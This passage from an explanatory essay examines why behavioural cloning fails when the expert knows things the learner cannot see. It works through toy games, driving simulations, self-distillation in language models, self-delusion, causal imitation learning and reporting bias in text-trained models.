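Behavioural cloning measures the divergence in the other direction, by how much probability the robot gives to what the person did, but this doesn't solve the problem. The robot can't produce a fast success, so the 95% of recordings that show one count against it whatever it does. It can improve its score only on the remaining 5%, by failing more often. The policy-averaging result doesn't cover this case, because Weihs and colleagues assume the learner can follow any policy based on its observations.

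Christiano preferred to return to maximising an objective. The system could infer what the person was trying to achieve and pursue that, or it could maximise a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. A rater could give slow stacking the top score even though no recording shows it. Christiano called maximisation the only response that "we really understand at the moment", but noted that it has its own problems.

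### Games in which the expert never needs to look

In small artificial games, researchers can calculate what the averaged policy should score and then check whether trained learners behave that way. In Poisoned Doors, a game designed by Weihs and colleagues, an agent chooses between four doors. The first door gives a reward of 1 but has a combination lock whose code never changes. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and which door gives 2 changes from round to round. The expert knows which door gives 2 and opens it immediately.

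The three unlocked doors look the same to the learner, so the best clone opens one of them at random. Its expected return is (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or −2/3. An agent that doesn't know where the prize is should enter the code to open the locked door and take the reward of 1, but the expert never does this. With n doors, the clone's expected return is −2(n − 3)/(n − 1), which approaches −2 as n grows.

The trained imitators scored −0.59, close to the predicted −0.67. Their score may be slightly higher because it is for the best of ten random settings of the training method. Reinforcement learning alone scored 0. It had no expert to mislead it, but it never found the right code among 59,049 possibilities. ADVISOR, a method from the same researchers that combines imitation with reward, scored the maximum of 1.

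The locked door resembles drug B, a choice that is safe without the missing fact. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, use a game with something closer to a question. One of two doors hides gold worth 10, and the other hides a tiger that costs 100. An agent can listen first for a cost of 1, and in the simplest version this always reveals where the tiger is. The expert already knows, so it never listens. The clone opens a door at random and can expect −45, while an agent that listened first would get 9. (Both figures leave out the usual small discount for delayed rewards.)

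They also describe a robot that learns to pick fruit by copying people. The people reach for fruit that looks ripe and leave it on the branch if it feels too hard. The robot has no sense of touch, so when it is unsure about a fruit, it should turn it round and inspect the other side. Nobody demonstrates this, because people can check ripeness by squeezing the fruit.

The clone's guesses can waste time even when they aren't dangerous. In another example from Weihs and colleagues, the goal lies at one end of a corridor and the agent starts in the middle, able to see only a short distance. The expert walks straight to the goal. If training gives equal weight to every position and every history of moves, the clone will step left or right at random until one end comes into view. With ten squares on each side and a view of one square, it would need 91 steps on average. An agent that picked a direction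 and turned back if it was wrong would need 19. (A clone that learned only from the expert's own walks might instead take its first random step as a sign of where the goal was, an error known as self-delusion.)

Weihs and colleagues varied how far the expert could see in a two-dimensional version, and trained 25 clones for each combination of views. The clones did nearly as well as their own view allowed when the expert saw no further than they did. Their performance dropped sharply when the expert saw even a little further, although the largest differences in view weren't always the most harmful. This is better evidence for the mechanism than a clone's poor score alone, because the researchers changed what the expert knew and the clone's behaviour changed with it.

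Another test used a grid crossed by rivers of lava, where the best possible score was 1. Imitation scored 0.88 when the grid was lit. In a second version, the grid was dark until the agent pressed a switch. The expert had the full map and could cross in the dark, so it never pressed the switch, and imitation scored 0.

### Restricting the view of a simulated driver

In *IGDrivSim*, Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in driving. They began with a controlled test in a 13 by 13 maze, where an agent had to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. An agent with a full view could always see the goal, while one with a partial view could see it only when it was inside a small window around the agent.

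The clone learned the best policy when it and the expert both had a full view. It also did so when both had a partial view, because the expert couldn't see the goal and had to search for it, which showed the clone how to search. The clone failed only when the expert had a full view and the clone had a partial one.

The driving test used Waymax, a simulator built on nine-second recordings of real traffic in six American cities. The researchers trained learners to copy human drivers in 152,808 scenes and tested them in 44,097 others. One learner received all the information the simulator had about the scene, while the other five had restricted or noisy views. Each learner was trained twice, first by cloning alone and then with a small added penalty for collisions and for leaving the road. The table gives the percentage of test scenes with at least one collision, or at least one departure from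 the road.

| What the learner sees | Collision, cloning alone | Collision, with penalty | Off road, cloning alone | Off road, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the simulator | 22.2 | 21.2 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Everything, but its own position is noisy | 22.3 | 20.9 | 8.7 | 7.3 |
| Vehicles disappear at random, 70% of the time | 23.0 | 21.7 | 8.0 | 6.9 |
| A circle of 6 metres | 23.5 | 22.7 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
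| A circle of 4 metres | 24.3 | 24.3 | 7.2 | 4.3 |
| A cone of 4 metres | 25.2 | 24.7 | 8.3 | 7.0 |

These results are much less clear than those from the maze. Restricting the view to a 4-metre cone raised the cloned driver's collision rate by only three percentage points, and the drivers with circular views left the road less often than the one that saw everything. The driver that saw everything still collided in more than a fifth of the scenes. Grislain and colleagues point out that it lacked some of the information the human drivers had, such as the sound of a horn. That may have contributed, but we can't tell how much from this test. Measuring it would require demonstrations from drivers who saw only what the learner sees, as in the maze.

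The penalty generally made the learners safer, so cloning alone had evidently missed better policies available to them. But missing information may not fully explain the improvement, because the penalty also has the learner practise in situations that its own driving leads to, which should reduce compounding errors. If missing information were the main problem, we would expect the penalty to help most where the view was narrowest. The results in the table don't support this. With the 4-metre cone, the narrowest view, the penalty reduced departures from the road by 1.3 points and collisions by 0.5, compared with about 1 point each with everything visible. But the share of time the car spent in a collision did fall most with the cone, from 5.7% to 3.7%.

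With the penalty, the cars braked hard when another vehicle or the edge of the road came into view. In the scenes the researchers inspected by hand, the human drivers had seen these things earlier and braked smoothly. A driver who can see only four metres ahead should sometimes brake hard, but people with normal sight seldom demonstrate hard braking.

### A language model copying itself

A human driver differs from a simulated car in much more than eyesight. Language models allow a cleaner comparison, because the expert and the learner can be the same model with different information. In on-policy self-distillation, the student attempts a mathematics problem, and the teacher is a copy of the same model that also has the worked solution. At each point in the student's attempt, the teacher gives a probability to every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards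 the teacher's.

The student writes the text and the teacher only scores it, so this isn't quite behavioural cloning. But Hossain and colleagues show that policy averaging applies at each token in the standard version of the method. The best student behaves like the teacher averaged over the solutions the teacher might have been looking at.

To find out where the hidden solution mattered, they cut off attempts by a small student model (1.7 billion parameters) partway and had the student and the teacher each finish them. On attempts that had originally failed, the teacher reached the right answer 77% of the time and the student 37%. On attempts that had originally succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. The hidden solution therefore helped the teacher mostly on the failed attempts, and about 70% of the training was on attempts that never reached a correct answer.

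Hossain and colleagues then trained mainly on attempts with a correct final answer. Scores on competition problems rose by 3.2 to 3.8 percentage points across three model sizes. The standard method had raised them by 3.05 points in the smallest model and 0.14 in the largest. This fits the theory, but most of the failed attempts were unfinished because they had hit a length limit, so some of the improvement may come simply from training on finished solutions.

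A teacher with the answer also has little reason to hesitate. Robert and Qader report that it writes fewer words such as "wait" and "maybe", and that the student learns to drop them too. The student needs these words because they often mark the points where it would reconsider and try another approach. Robert and Qader cite Kaur and colleagues, who found that accuracy fell by up to 17% in relative terms in models trained to reason at length. Giving the teacher the same information helped models trained only to follow instructions.

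*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) compares two sets of 800 correct answers as training data for a reasoning model. The answers written without help averaged about 12,000 tokens. Those written with the solution in view averaged about 2,000 and expressed much less doubt. A filter for wrong answers would have removed nothing from either set, but the short answers taught the model a way of reasoning that works only when the solution is available.

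Hossain and colleagues also prove that the best student is, on average, at least as uncertain about the next token as the teacher. This is compatible with the loss of "wait" and "maybe". The cloned pharmacist, for example, chooses the drug at random where the real pharmacist was certain, but it never voices doubt because she never had any.

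## Why do more demonstrations not reveal the missing knowledge?

The cloned pharmacist guesses about allergies because the transcripts it was trained on leave out the allergy record. Although most machine learning systems improve with more data, a model could train on a million transcripts like these without detecting that anything is missing.

### Two clerks with the same transcripts

In each of two hypothetical pharmacies, one customer in ten is allergic to drug A. In the first, a careful clerk reads every customer's allergy record and gives allergic customers a substitute, drug B. In the second, a careless clerk ignores allergies and picks between the drugs at random, choosing A 90% of the time. Neither clerk mentions allergies. Both sets of transcripts show A in nine visits out of ten, in no particular order, and any sequence of sales is equally probable from either clerk. Someone who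 initially thinks the transcripts are twenty times more likely to come from the careful clerk than the careless one will still think so after reading a million of them.

Records of later reactions would quickly distinguish the careless clerk from the careful one. The careful clerk would never cause a reaction, while the careless clerk gives A to an allergic customer in 9% of visits. If all those customers had a reaction and it was recorded, the chance of fifty visits with no recorded reaction would be less than 1%.

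A learner that relies only on the transcripts must therefore behave the same way in both pharmacies. Its cost in each is 9.45 per visit, in the units used earlier. This matches the careless clerk's cost, but the careful clerk makes no mistakes. The transcripts alone therefore can't guarantee that a clone will perform as well as the expert it copies.

A learner could still avoid acting badly if it knew the costs and knew that it could ask. Asking every customer costs 1 per visit in both pharmacies, so the learner wouldn't need to know which clerk it was copying. But it couldn't learn any of this from the transcripts.

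Connecting the clone to the allergy records after training wouldn't solve the problem either. A perverse clerk could read the records and give A to every allergic customer, and B to one in nine of the others. He too would hand out A in 90% of visits. The transcripts therefore don't determine whether a clone that first gets the records after training should use them as the careful clerk does or as the perverse one does. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes a theorem about such cases, called "Catastrophic Imitation". It assumes that the hidden information has at least as many possible values as there are actions and doesn't affect which situation comes next. Under those conditions, there are pairs of disastrously different expert policies that a learner can't distinguish using the demonstrations.

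*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) proves a general form of the two-clerks argument. If two models of the world produce the same observed data, but no single policy would match the expert's results in both, the learner can't count on matching the expert. In the paper's example, a drone records the speeds and positions of cars on a motorway but not their tail lights, which the human drivers use to decide when to slow down. In a simplified version, where every quantity has only two values, the human driver always scores 1. A clone that reproduces the driver's recorded behaviour perfectly scores 0.5, the same as a coin toss, and more drone footage wouldn't change that.

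### Mistaking a guess for evidence

So far, the clone has made one guess per customer, but another error appears when it has to continue after guessing. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this error self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* and explain it with a small game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The learner trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, and these records show a prize every time.

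The learner doesn't know where the prize is, so it opens box 1 or box 2 with equal probability. Suppose it picks box 1. If it treats this choice as it would treat the expert's, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the prize is in box 1 as

P(prize in 1 | chose 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

The 1 is the probability that the expert would choose box 1 if the prize were there, and the 0 is the probability that the expert would choose box 1 if the prize were in box 2. The learner chose box 1 at random but is now certain that the prize is there, and it would have been just as certain about box 2 if it had chosen that instead.

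The expert's choice is evidence because his knowledge caused it. The learner's choice has no such cause, so the calculation should leave out the terms for how likely the choice was. Only the initial odds remain:

P(prize in 1 | do(chose 1)) = ½ / (½ + ½) = ½.

The "do" marks the choice as an intervention, an action imposed from outside that doesn't depend on the hidden fact. The learner should therefore learn from the effects of its actions, such as what it finds in the box, but not from having taken them.

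This calculation requires knowing what causes what. If opening a box made the prize appear there, the learner's certainty would be justified. The expert's records fit that explanation equally well, since they show a prize in every box he opened. As in the two-clerks problem, more records wouldn't help.

### Why failure can increase confidence

Self-delusion does more damage when the learner acts many times. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a row of five slot machines, or "arms". The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time.

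Suppose the learner pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. A loss is only a third as likely on the best arm as on any other, so the learner should divide its odds that arm 3 is best by three. But if it also treats its own pull as an expert's, it multiplies those odds by six, because the expert pulls the best arm six times as often as any other. Together, the two updates double the odds. The learner's probability that arm 3 is best rises from 20% to 33% after one loss and to 50% after two, when it should fall to about 8% and then 3%.

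Ortega and colleagues print three runs of twenty rounds for each of two learners. Arm 1 was the best arm in every run. The learner that treated its own pulls as evidence found arm 1 in one run, but settled on arm 2 in another and on arm 3 in the third, where it won only five of the twenty rounds. The learner that treated its pulls as interventions tried more arms early on, and by the end of all three runs it was pulling arm 1 almost every time. These runs are better as an illustration than as a test, because they repeat a single arm more often than we would expect from copying an expert who picks his favourite 60% of the time.

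### An obstacle other than scarcity

Ortega and colleagues argue that more data would not correct the learner, even if the dataset contained every possible sequence of pulls and payouts. The slot-machine expert makes mistakes, so enough recordings would include every sequence, even long losing streaks on arm 3.

In the recordings, arm 3 pays out 55% of the time, because the expert pulls it mostly when it is the best arm. When the learner picks arm 3 at random, it pays out 35% of the time. The learner needs the 35% figure, but more recordings only make its estimate of the 55% figure more precise.

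Training the learner on its own mistakes runs into the same difficulty. Suppose the learner practises on a recording in which the expert pulled arm 1, but the learner picks arm 3. The recording doesn't include what would have happened after that choice. The engineer could switch to another recording that begins with arm 3, but that recording may come from a game with a different best arm.

Ortega and colleagues' remedy, which they call counterfactual teaching, is to involve the expert in training, much as DAgger does. At each step, the learner trains on the action that an expert who knows the hidden fact would have taken, but the game continues from the learner's own action. The learner finds out that the payouts are evidence of what the expert will do next and that its own earlier pulls are not.

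Ortega and colleagues argue that a learner needs the expert's corrections when there is information hidden from it, however powerful the model is and however much data it has. If compounding errors were the only problem, a learner that predicted the expert perfectly would hardly need them. The expert can't provide corrections when the learner has only a fixed dataset, as with most text on the internet. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described learning from such a dataset as an open problem.

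Counterfactual teaching also doesn't teach a learner to look for missing information. The learner will still open one of the two boxes at random, though it won't be sure it has found the prize. Even if it could first shake the boxes and listen for the frog, it wouldn't, because an expert who knows where the prize is never needs to. The slot machines are easier because every pull provides some information, even if the learner isn't looking for it.

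### Retraining a model on its own actions

If no expert is available, a model may still be able to learn from its own results. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a simulated padlock that had 15 switches. The correct settings for the first ten switches were the same in every game, while those for the last five changed. The experts knew the whole code, so the lock always opened as soon as they set the last switch. A small network similar to a language model was trained on these games but had no information about the last five settings. It flipped some switches and then predicted that the lock would open.

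Douglas and colleagues then trained the network further on its own games, marking those in which the lock hadn't opened as failures. This removed most of its false confidence. Their measure of delusion, which compares the network's prediction that the lock was open with the truth, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. As we would expect, the retraining didn't teach the network the code, and its rate of finding the right one rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. Copying experts had still taught it a good deal, since a network trained only on random play reached 0.05%.

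Ortega and colleagues warn that a language model that retrains on its own text will only confirm its delusions, which seems to contradict this result. But the padlock games recorded whether the lock had opened, and a model's own text, once mixed with other text, usually has no such record of success or failure.

Douglas and colleagues also describe a related error in which the hidden information is the player's skill. In a card game of three rounds, a player who picks diamonds every time always wins, and one who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever they play next. Any other sequence loses. A model that trains on random players and then imitates the winners starts with a heart two times out of three, because most random players who start with a diamond later pick something else and lose. The model itself would keep picking diamonds, but it chooses its first card as though a random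 player would play the remaining rounds.

Repeatedly retraining a model on its own successes provably removes this error and leads to the best possible policy in finite games. The proof requires the model to start by giving every action some probability in every situation. A model trained to copy a pharmacist that gave no probability to asking about allergies would never ask, so retraining would have no successful question to build on. A real language model gives almost any sentence a tiny probability, so the question might turn up eventually, though perhaps very rarely.

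All of this evidence comes from toy games, as Douglas and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest, but did not test, that something similar happens in full-size language models. For example, a model that is uncertain who wrote a research paper may guess "Maxwell". That guess then becomes part of the model's input, and the model may continue as if Maxwell's authorship were established.

### When the surroundings reveal the missing fact

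Self-delusion matters little if the learner can soon observe what the expert knew. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down on icy days, even where they can't see ice. A model that copies these drivers but doesn't have the forecast may take its own high speed as a sign that there is no ice. If it can detect at once that the car is slipping, that evidence will outweigh the false clue from its speed. The delusion is worst when the expert's actions reveal the hidden fact and the surroundings reveal little about it.

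Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) measured this balance in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, using five arms and an expert who knew the right one. They varied how often the expert made mistakes and how often the feedback after a pull was wrong. One learner interpreted its history as if the expert had chosen every pull, as a clone does. The other treated the pulls as its own and discounted them as evidence of which arm was right. After 2,000 rounds, this second learner matched the expert except when the feedback was wrong exactly half the time and so carried no information. Neither learner could succeed in that case.

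The cloned learner matched the expert at some settings and failed completely at others, with a sharp boundary between them. Where it failed, it picked an arm at random and kept pulling it for the rest of the game, so it was right in one game out of five. Swamy and colleagues call this latching, and note that engineers had already seen it in self-driving cars that kept steering, braking or accelerating because they had just been doing so. The clone did better over a wider range of feedback when the expert made more mistakes. A careless expert's choice is weaker evidence of which arm is right, so the learner overrates its own choices less.

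A model that copies an expert can perform worse when given a longer memory. Swamy and colleagues trained simulated running robots to copy an expert that knew the target speed. In one task, the robots could observe only whether they were above or below that speed. Robots trained by cloning performed worse on average when they could use the last five time steps instead of just the current one, even though the earlier steps held clues to the target speed. Robots that received an expert's corrections as they ran showed no such sharp decline.

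Swamy and colleagues prove that learners that practise in the environment can match the expert's average performance in the long run. Two of the conditions are that the learner can eventually identify the hidden fact and can recover from early mistakes. Both are reasonable for a slot machine, where a wasted pull costs little, but much less so in the pharmacy, where a customer may come in only once and the first mistake may kill him.

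Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues go further and prove that demonstrations alone can sometimes be enough, weakening Ortega and colleagues' negative result. They assume that the hidden fact stays the same throughout each demonstration, that there are infinitely many demonstrations of infinite length, and that the expert tries every action in every situation infinitely often. The learner can then work out from each demonstration how that environment responds to every action. When it acts for itself, it compares the responses it gets with those in the demonstrations, and copies the experts whose environments responded the same way. The careful clerk's transcripts can't meet these conditions, because meeting them would require him to keep giving penicillin to allergic customers.

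Their practical method replaces infinite demonstrations with exploration. The learner first tries actions in the environment and learns how its responses depend on the hidden fact. It uses this to estimate the fact in each demonstration, then learns what the expert does for each estimate. The method outperformed ordinary cloning in their simulated tasks. It suits a car that can practise on an icy test track better than a pharmacy, where exploring could mean giving penicillin to allergic patients.

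### Knowing what causes what

When the learner can't experiment, it may help if someone supplies a causal diagram, which shows which quantities influence which others. Zhang and colleagues work out exactly when such a diagram guarantees that copying will reproduce the expert's results. The learner must observe a set of facts that accounts for every link between the expert's action and the outcome, apart from the effects of the action itself. An allergy creates such a link because it influences both the choice of drug and what happens to the customer, so the condition fails if the learner can't observe it. In the motorway example, copying would work if the tail light influenced the human driver but not how well the drive went.

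The diagram can also show which information to ignore. In another motorway test, the data included the braking of a car in the next lane, which depended on the same tail light and on the weather. The weather also affected how well the drive went. When a clone used the neighbour's braking as a clue to the tail light, the weather influenced its speed, though it hadn't influenced the human drivers' speed in this model. The distribution of the clone's results differed from the human drivers' by 0.29 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.002 for a clone that ignored the neighbour.

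Even when the diagram alone doesn't guarantee that the learner can match the expert, the specific probabilities in the data may make it possible. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the expert succeeds 82% of the time, and the data include the action, an intermediate effect and the outcome. From these, the learner can calculate that always taking one particular action would also succeed 82% of the time. This calculation requires records of outcomes, which would also have exposed the careless clerk.

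Later work has extended the approach. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) covers tasks with several actions in a row, such as driving when the learner has video of the road but can't hear the horns. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate facts that only the expert sees from disturbances that neither the expert nor the learner sees. They use the earlier part of each demonstration to help correct for hidden influences, and prove that this limits the size of the imitation gap, though not that it closes the gap.

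*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) extends the method to long tasks. In its test environments, every method that ignored the causal structure failed to learn anything meaningful, while the paper's two new methods sometimes outperformed the expert. These results are further evidence that ordinary copying fails when information is hidden, and that a learner with the right causal diagram can sometimes overcome this.

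However, an engineer can't work out the diagram from the transcripts. The careful clerk's diagram has an arrow from the allergy record to the drug and the careless clerk's doesn't, yet their transcripts are the same. From the correct diagram for the careful clerk's pharmacy, an engineer would learn only that copying can't be relied on to work. That is still useful, because the engineer couldn't learn it from the clone itself.

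Most people would guess that the transcripts came from the careful clerk, because they know that pharmacies keep records and pharmacists read them. This is a prior, a belief held before seeing the data. The transcripts neither strengthen nor weaken it, but a learner with this prior could reason that the clerk probably knew something the learner doesn't, and that it should therefore ask. Behavioural cloning gives the learner no reason to ask, because never asking gives the lowest training loss, whichever clerk the learner believes produced the transcripts.

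### Knowing or not caring

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would make the expert's behaviour sensible, so that the learner can work out for itself how to achieve what the expert wants. But what people do depends on both what they want and what they know, and the transcripts record neither. When a pharmacist hands over penicillin without asking about allergies, she may know that the customer isn't allergic, or she may not care.

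A learner that is wrong about what the expert knows can badly misjudge her goals. Suppose the learner assumes that she knows only what the transcript shows, and that asking a question carries a penalty of 1. Giving penicillin to a customer who has a one in ten chance of being allergic carries an expected penalty of a tenth of that for a reaction. If she gives it without asking, the learner must conclude that the penalty for a reaction is at most 10. The true penalty was 100, so the learner would underestimate her concern for her customers by at least a factor of ten.

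A learner that considers that she may have read the record avoids this mistake. But it then can't infer anything about how long a question takes from the fact that she didn't ask. She already has the answer, so she would skip the question whether it took a second or an hour.

The tiger game that Vuorio and colleagues published in 2024 raises the same problem. Its expert never listens, so the demonstrations don't show how unpleasant listening is. Many different rewards explain the expert's behaviour equally well, and a method that infers rewards may penalise every situation the expert never entered, including those in which an agent listens.

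The proposed solution is for the learner's designers to supply what the demonstrations leave out. The learner infers what it can about the reward from the demonstrations, and the designers add a prior for the penalty on exploratory actions that the expert never took. The learner also practises in a simulator where the tiger is behind either door equally often. It then looks for the policy with the best expected result given its remaining uncertainty. Because it doesn't copy the expert directly, it can listen for the tiger even though the expert never did.

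The designers' estimate of the penalty for listening or asking needn't be very accurate. Opening a door at random has an expected return of −45, and opening the right one gives 10, so listening once is better than guessing if the penalty is less than 55. In the pharmacy, asking every customer is better than giving everyone the substitute if the penalty for a question is less than 4.5. But the designers have to decide which unseen actions to give a prior. Any pharmacist could tell them to include a question about allergies, but the designers might well not think of asking a customer with a fever whether he has just come back from Ghana.

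## Does training on vast amounts of text supply what people leave unsaid?

The designers of a pharmacy model might forget the question about Ghana, but they may not need to remember it. Travel clinics, medical textbooks and newspapers all warn that a fever after a trip to West Africa may be malaria. A language model trained on a large share of published text has probably processed this warning many times before it is trained on any pharmacy transcripts.

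The hopeful argument is that someone else has usually published what any one expert leaves out. MYCIN's rules didn't explain why tetracycline is wrong for young children, but pharmacology textbooks do. A model that had learned this material would have a good prior for interpreting the transcripts, and could infer many of the things the pharmacist left unsaid, as a colleague would.

Training on vast amounts of text works best for specialist knowledge, because textbooks state it. It is less clear that training on more text will supply common sense, since writers assume their readers already have it and may not write it down.

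### More murders than breaths

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, measured how much text misrepresents ordinary life, using counts from about a trillion words of web text collected around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times. "Hugged" was also less common than "murdered", and "was late" was fifteen times as common as "was on time".

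They found the same distortion in mentions of accidents. In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed 101,474 times and planes 83 times, but the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. The comparison is rough because the text wasn't limited to one country or year. They also found that KNEXT, a program that turns sentences into general claims about the world, had extracted "a person may have eyes" almost a million times and "a person may have a spleen" fewer than 1,600 times.

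People leave things unsaid partly because they follow Grice's maxim that speakers shouldn't say more than they need to. Gordon and Van Durme add that people also write about what they care about. A report of a forest fire will give the number of homes destroyed, even if that number is unsurprising, but won't mention the chipmunks. Some knowledge, such as the fact that you can't grab something out of reach, hardly ever appears in text because people learn it before they can speak.

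A model that relied on word frequencies would inherit people's bias in what they mention. How often a thing appears in text depends on how often it happens and how readily people mention it when it does, and a word count gives only the product of the two. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) reports that "green banana" is about 4.3 times as common as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. If one in ten bananas is green and the rest are yellow, writers must mention the colour of a green banana about 39 times as readily as that of a yellow one. If only one in a hundred is green, the figure is about 430. The count fits both cases equally well, and counting more books would make the 4.3 more precise without showing which case is true.

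Lenat's Cyc once made this kind of mistake without counting words. Gordon and Van Durme quote his recollection that it inferred everyone born before 1900 was famous, because it only had entries for famous people from earlier times.

### What a story gives away

Text also contains indirect evidence about ordinary facts, and Gordon and Van Durme list several kinds. Someone who writes "both my legs hurt" assumes that people have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often do, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep every day. Because these writers are reporting something unusual, their sentences also hint at what is normal. In *Using Textual Patterns to Learn Expected Event Frequencies*, Gordon and Schubert used simple patterns to estimate how often people do ordinary things, such as eat a sandwich or get married.

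A language model can learn patterns that nobody has listed for it. Suppose a boy in a story hides from his brother at the bottom of a swimming pool and, a minute later, bursts to the surface gasping. The story never states that people need air all the time, but a model that has captured this fact will give "gasping" a higher probability than one that hasn't, so its training loss will be lower. The same knowledge also lowers the loss on stories about smoke, diving and choking.

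In principle, then, a model could learn from text what the text never states. Gordon and Van Durme were cautious about this in 2013. They noted that even in their more promising constructions, "plane that crashed" appears far more often than "plane that landed", and suggested that reporting bias might at worst limit what machines can learn from text.

### The first tests on language models

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, repeated these comparisons with the language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They used American statistics to estimate how often various things happen in a person's life, from blinking to being murdered. They then measured the probability each model assigned to each verb after openings such as "The person is". BERT assigned the highest probability, 7.5%, to "killed".

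The models improved on simple word counts for some everyday actions, such as blinking and eating, but did worse on breathing and thinking. They also overestimated rare events such as dying, even more than the word counts did. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real frequencies was 2.94 for the word counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2. This test is a slightly unfair measure of the models, since the probability of a word in a sentence isn't an estimate of how often the event occurs, and a model that predicts "killed" may be predicting very well what people write.

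In another test, models had to choose the more plausible of two causes or effects. For example, if a girl finds a bug in her cereal, does she lose her appetite or pour milk in the bowl? The best model, the largest GPT-2, chose correctly 61% of the time, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 55%. Shwartz and Choi tried adding sentences about disappointed expectations, the kind that Gordon and Van Durme had recommended. This usually lowered the scores, because the word "not" had little effect on the models.

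Shwartz and Choi also hid the colour words in Wikipedia sentences and had models fill them in. The large version of BERT gave the original word 56.4% of the time, and 70.1% after further training on similar sentences. But the right answers came from the same sort of text that causes the problem, and Shwartz and Choi point out that they included oddities such as a "blue cat". A high score therefore shows that a model can reproduce Wikipedia's colour words, which may not be the usual colours of the things described.

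Paik and colleagues avoided this by asking workers on a crowdsourcing site to rate how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of eleven colours. Of these objects, 198, such as carrots and spinach, had a single typical colour according to the ratings. Writers have least reason to state the colour of these objects, and in Google Books a colour word came before them only 5.6% of the time, compared with 20.3% for things like shirts and cars that can be any colour.

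The models did no better than counting words. For the single-colour objects, the colour that appeared most often in the books was correct 43.9% of the time. RoBERTa scored 42.9%, GPT-2 40.4% and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, 34.3%. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the models' colour rankings had an average correlation of 63 with the books and 40 with people. CLIP, a model trained on images with their captions, did better than the text-only models once each had some training on the colour ratings. Paik and colleagues concluded that training on text alone is inherently limited.

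A year later, Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, extended the tests to shape, material, size and which objects appear together in pictures. They reported that larger models did no better and that the training data must be what matters, but their evidence on model size was mixed. The larger BERT named the right colour more often than the smaller one with hand-written prompts (30% against 12%), but less often with tuned ones (30% against 47%). Both models were also tiny by later standards.

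### Larger models and typical colours

In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested much larger models on Paik and colleagues' objects. Each prompt said that most objects of one kind, such as bananas, are known to have a certain colour, and the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the eleven possible colours. The table gives their results for single-colour objects when the prompt included five worked examples. The last two columns show how the model's ranking of the colours correlates with people's ranking and with the ranking from word counts.

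| Source of the answer | Parameters | Typical colour right (%) | Correlation with people | Correlation with word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts in Google's books | – | 43.9 | 44.2 | 100 |
| GPT-3 ada | 350 million | 19.7 | 21.7 | 42.3 |
| GPT-3 babbage | 1.3 billion | 32.3 | 35.0 | 50.3 |
| GPT-3 curie | 6.7 billion | 53.5 | 47.3 | 55.9 |
| GPT-3 davinci | 175 billion | 82.3 | 59.9 | 53.3 |
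| PaLM | 8 billion | 53.0 | 50.9 | 60.7 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 73.2 | 58.5 | 58.5 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 80.8 | 63.1 | 57.0 |

(OpenAI hadn't disclosed the sizes of the GPT-3 models, so those figures are outside estimates.)

Across all 521 objects, including those with several typical colours, the largest PaLM model was right most often, at 64.9%, against 36.3% for word counts. Liu and colleagues also report that of ten errors PaLM made on single-colour objects, only one was a clear mistake, when it answered that picnic baskets are red.

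As the GPT-3 models grew, they at first correlated more strongly with both the word counts and people. Between the last two sizes, correlation with people kept rising while correlation with the word counts slipped. PaLM's correlation with the word counts fell with each increase in size. This is what we would expect if small models learn which words go together and larger ones make more use of indirect evidence.

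Other explanations are possible. Liu and colleagues took their word counts from Google's books and Wikipedia, which may differ from the text the models trained on, and they counted only phrases of two or three words. A large model might have memorised a longer passage that states the colour outright, or learned that a colour after the word "most" is usually the ordinary one. Which of these happened may not matter much here, because in each case the model learned a fact that someone relying on simple counts would get wrong, but it would matter for predicting which other facts a model will learn.

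The worked examples also raised the largest PaLM's accuracy on single-colour objects, from 53.0% to 80.8%. The examples didn't contain the answers, so PaLM must already have had many facts that it didn't use without them. Similarly, a model can have learned that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, and still advise someone to leave the car at home and walk there.

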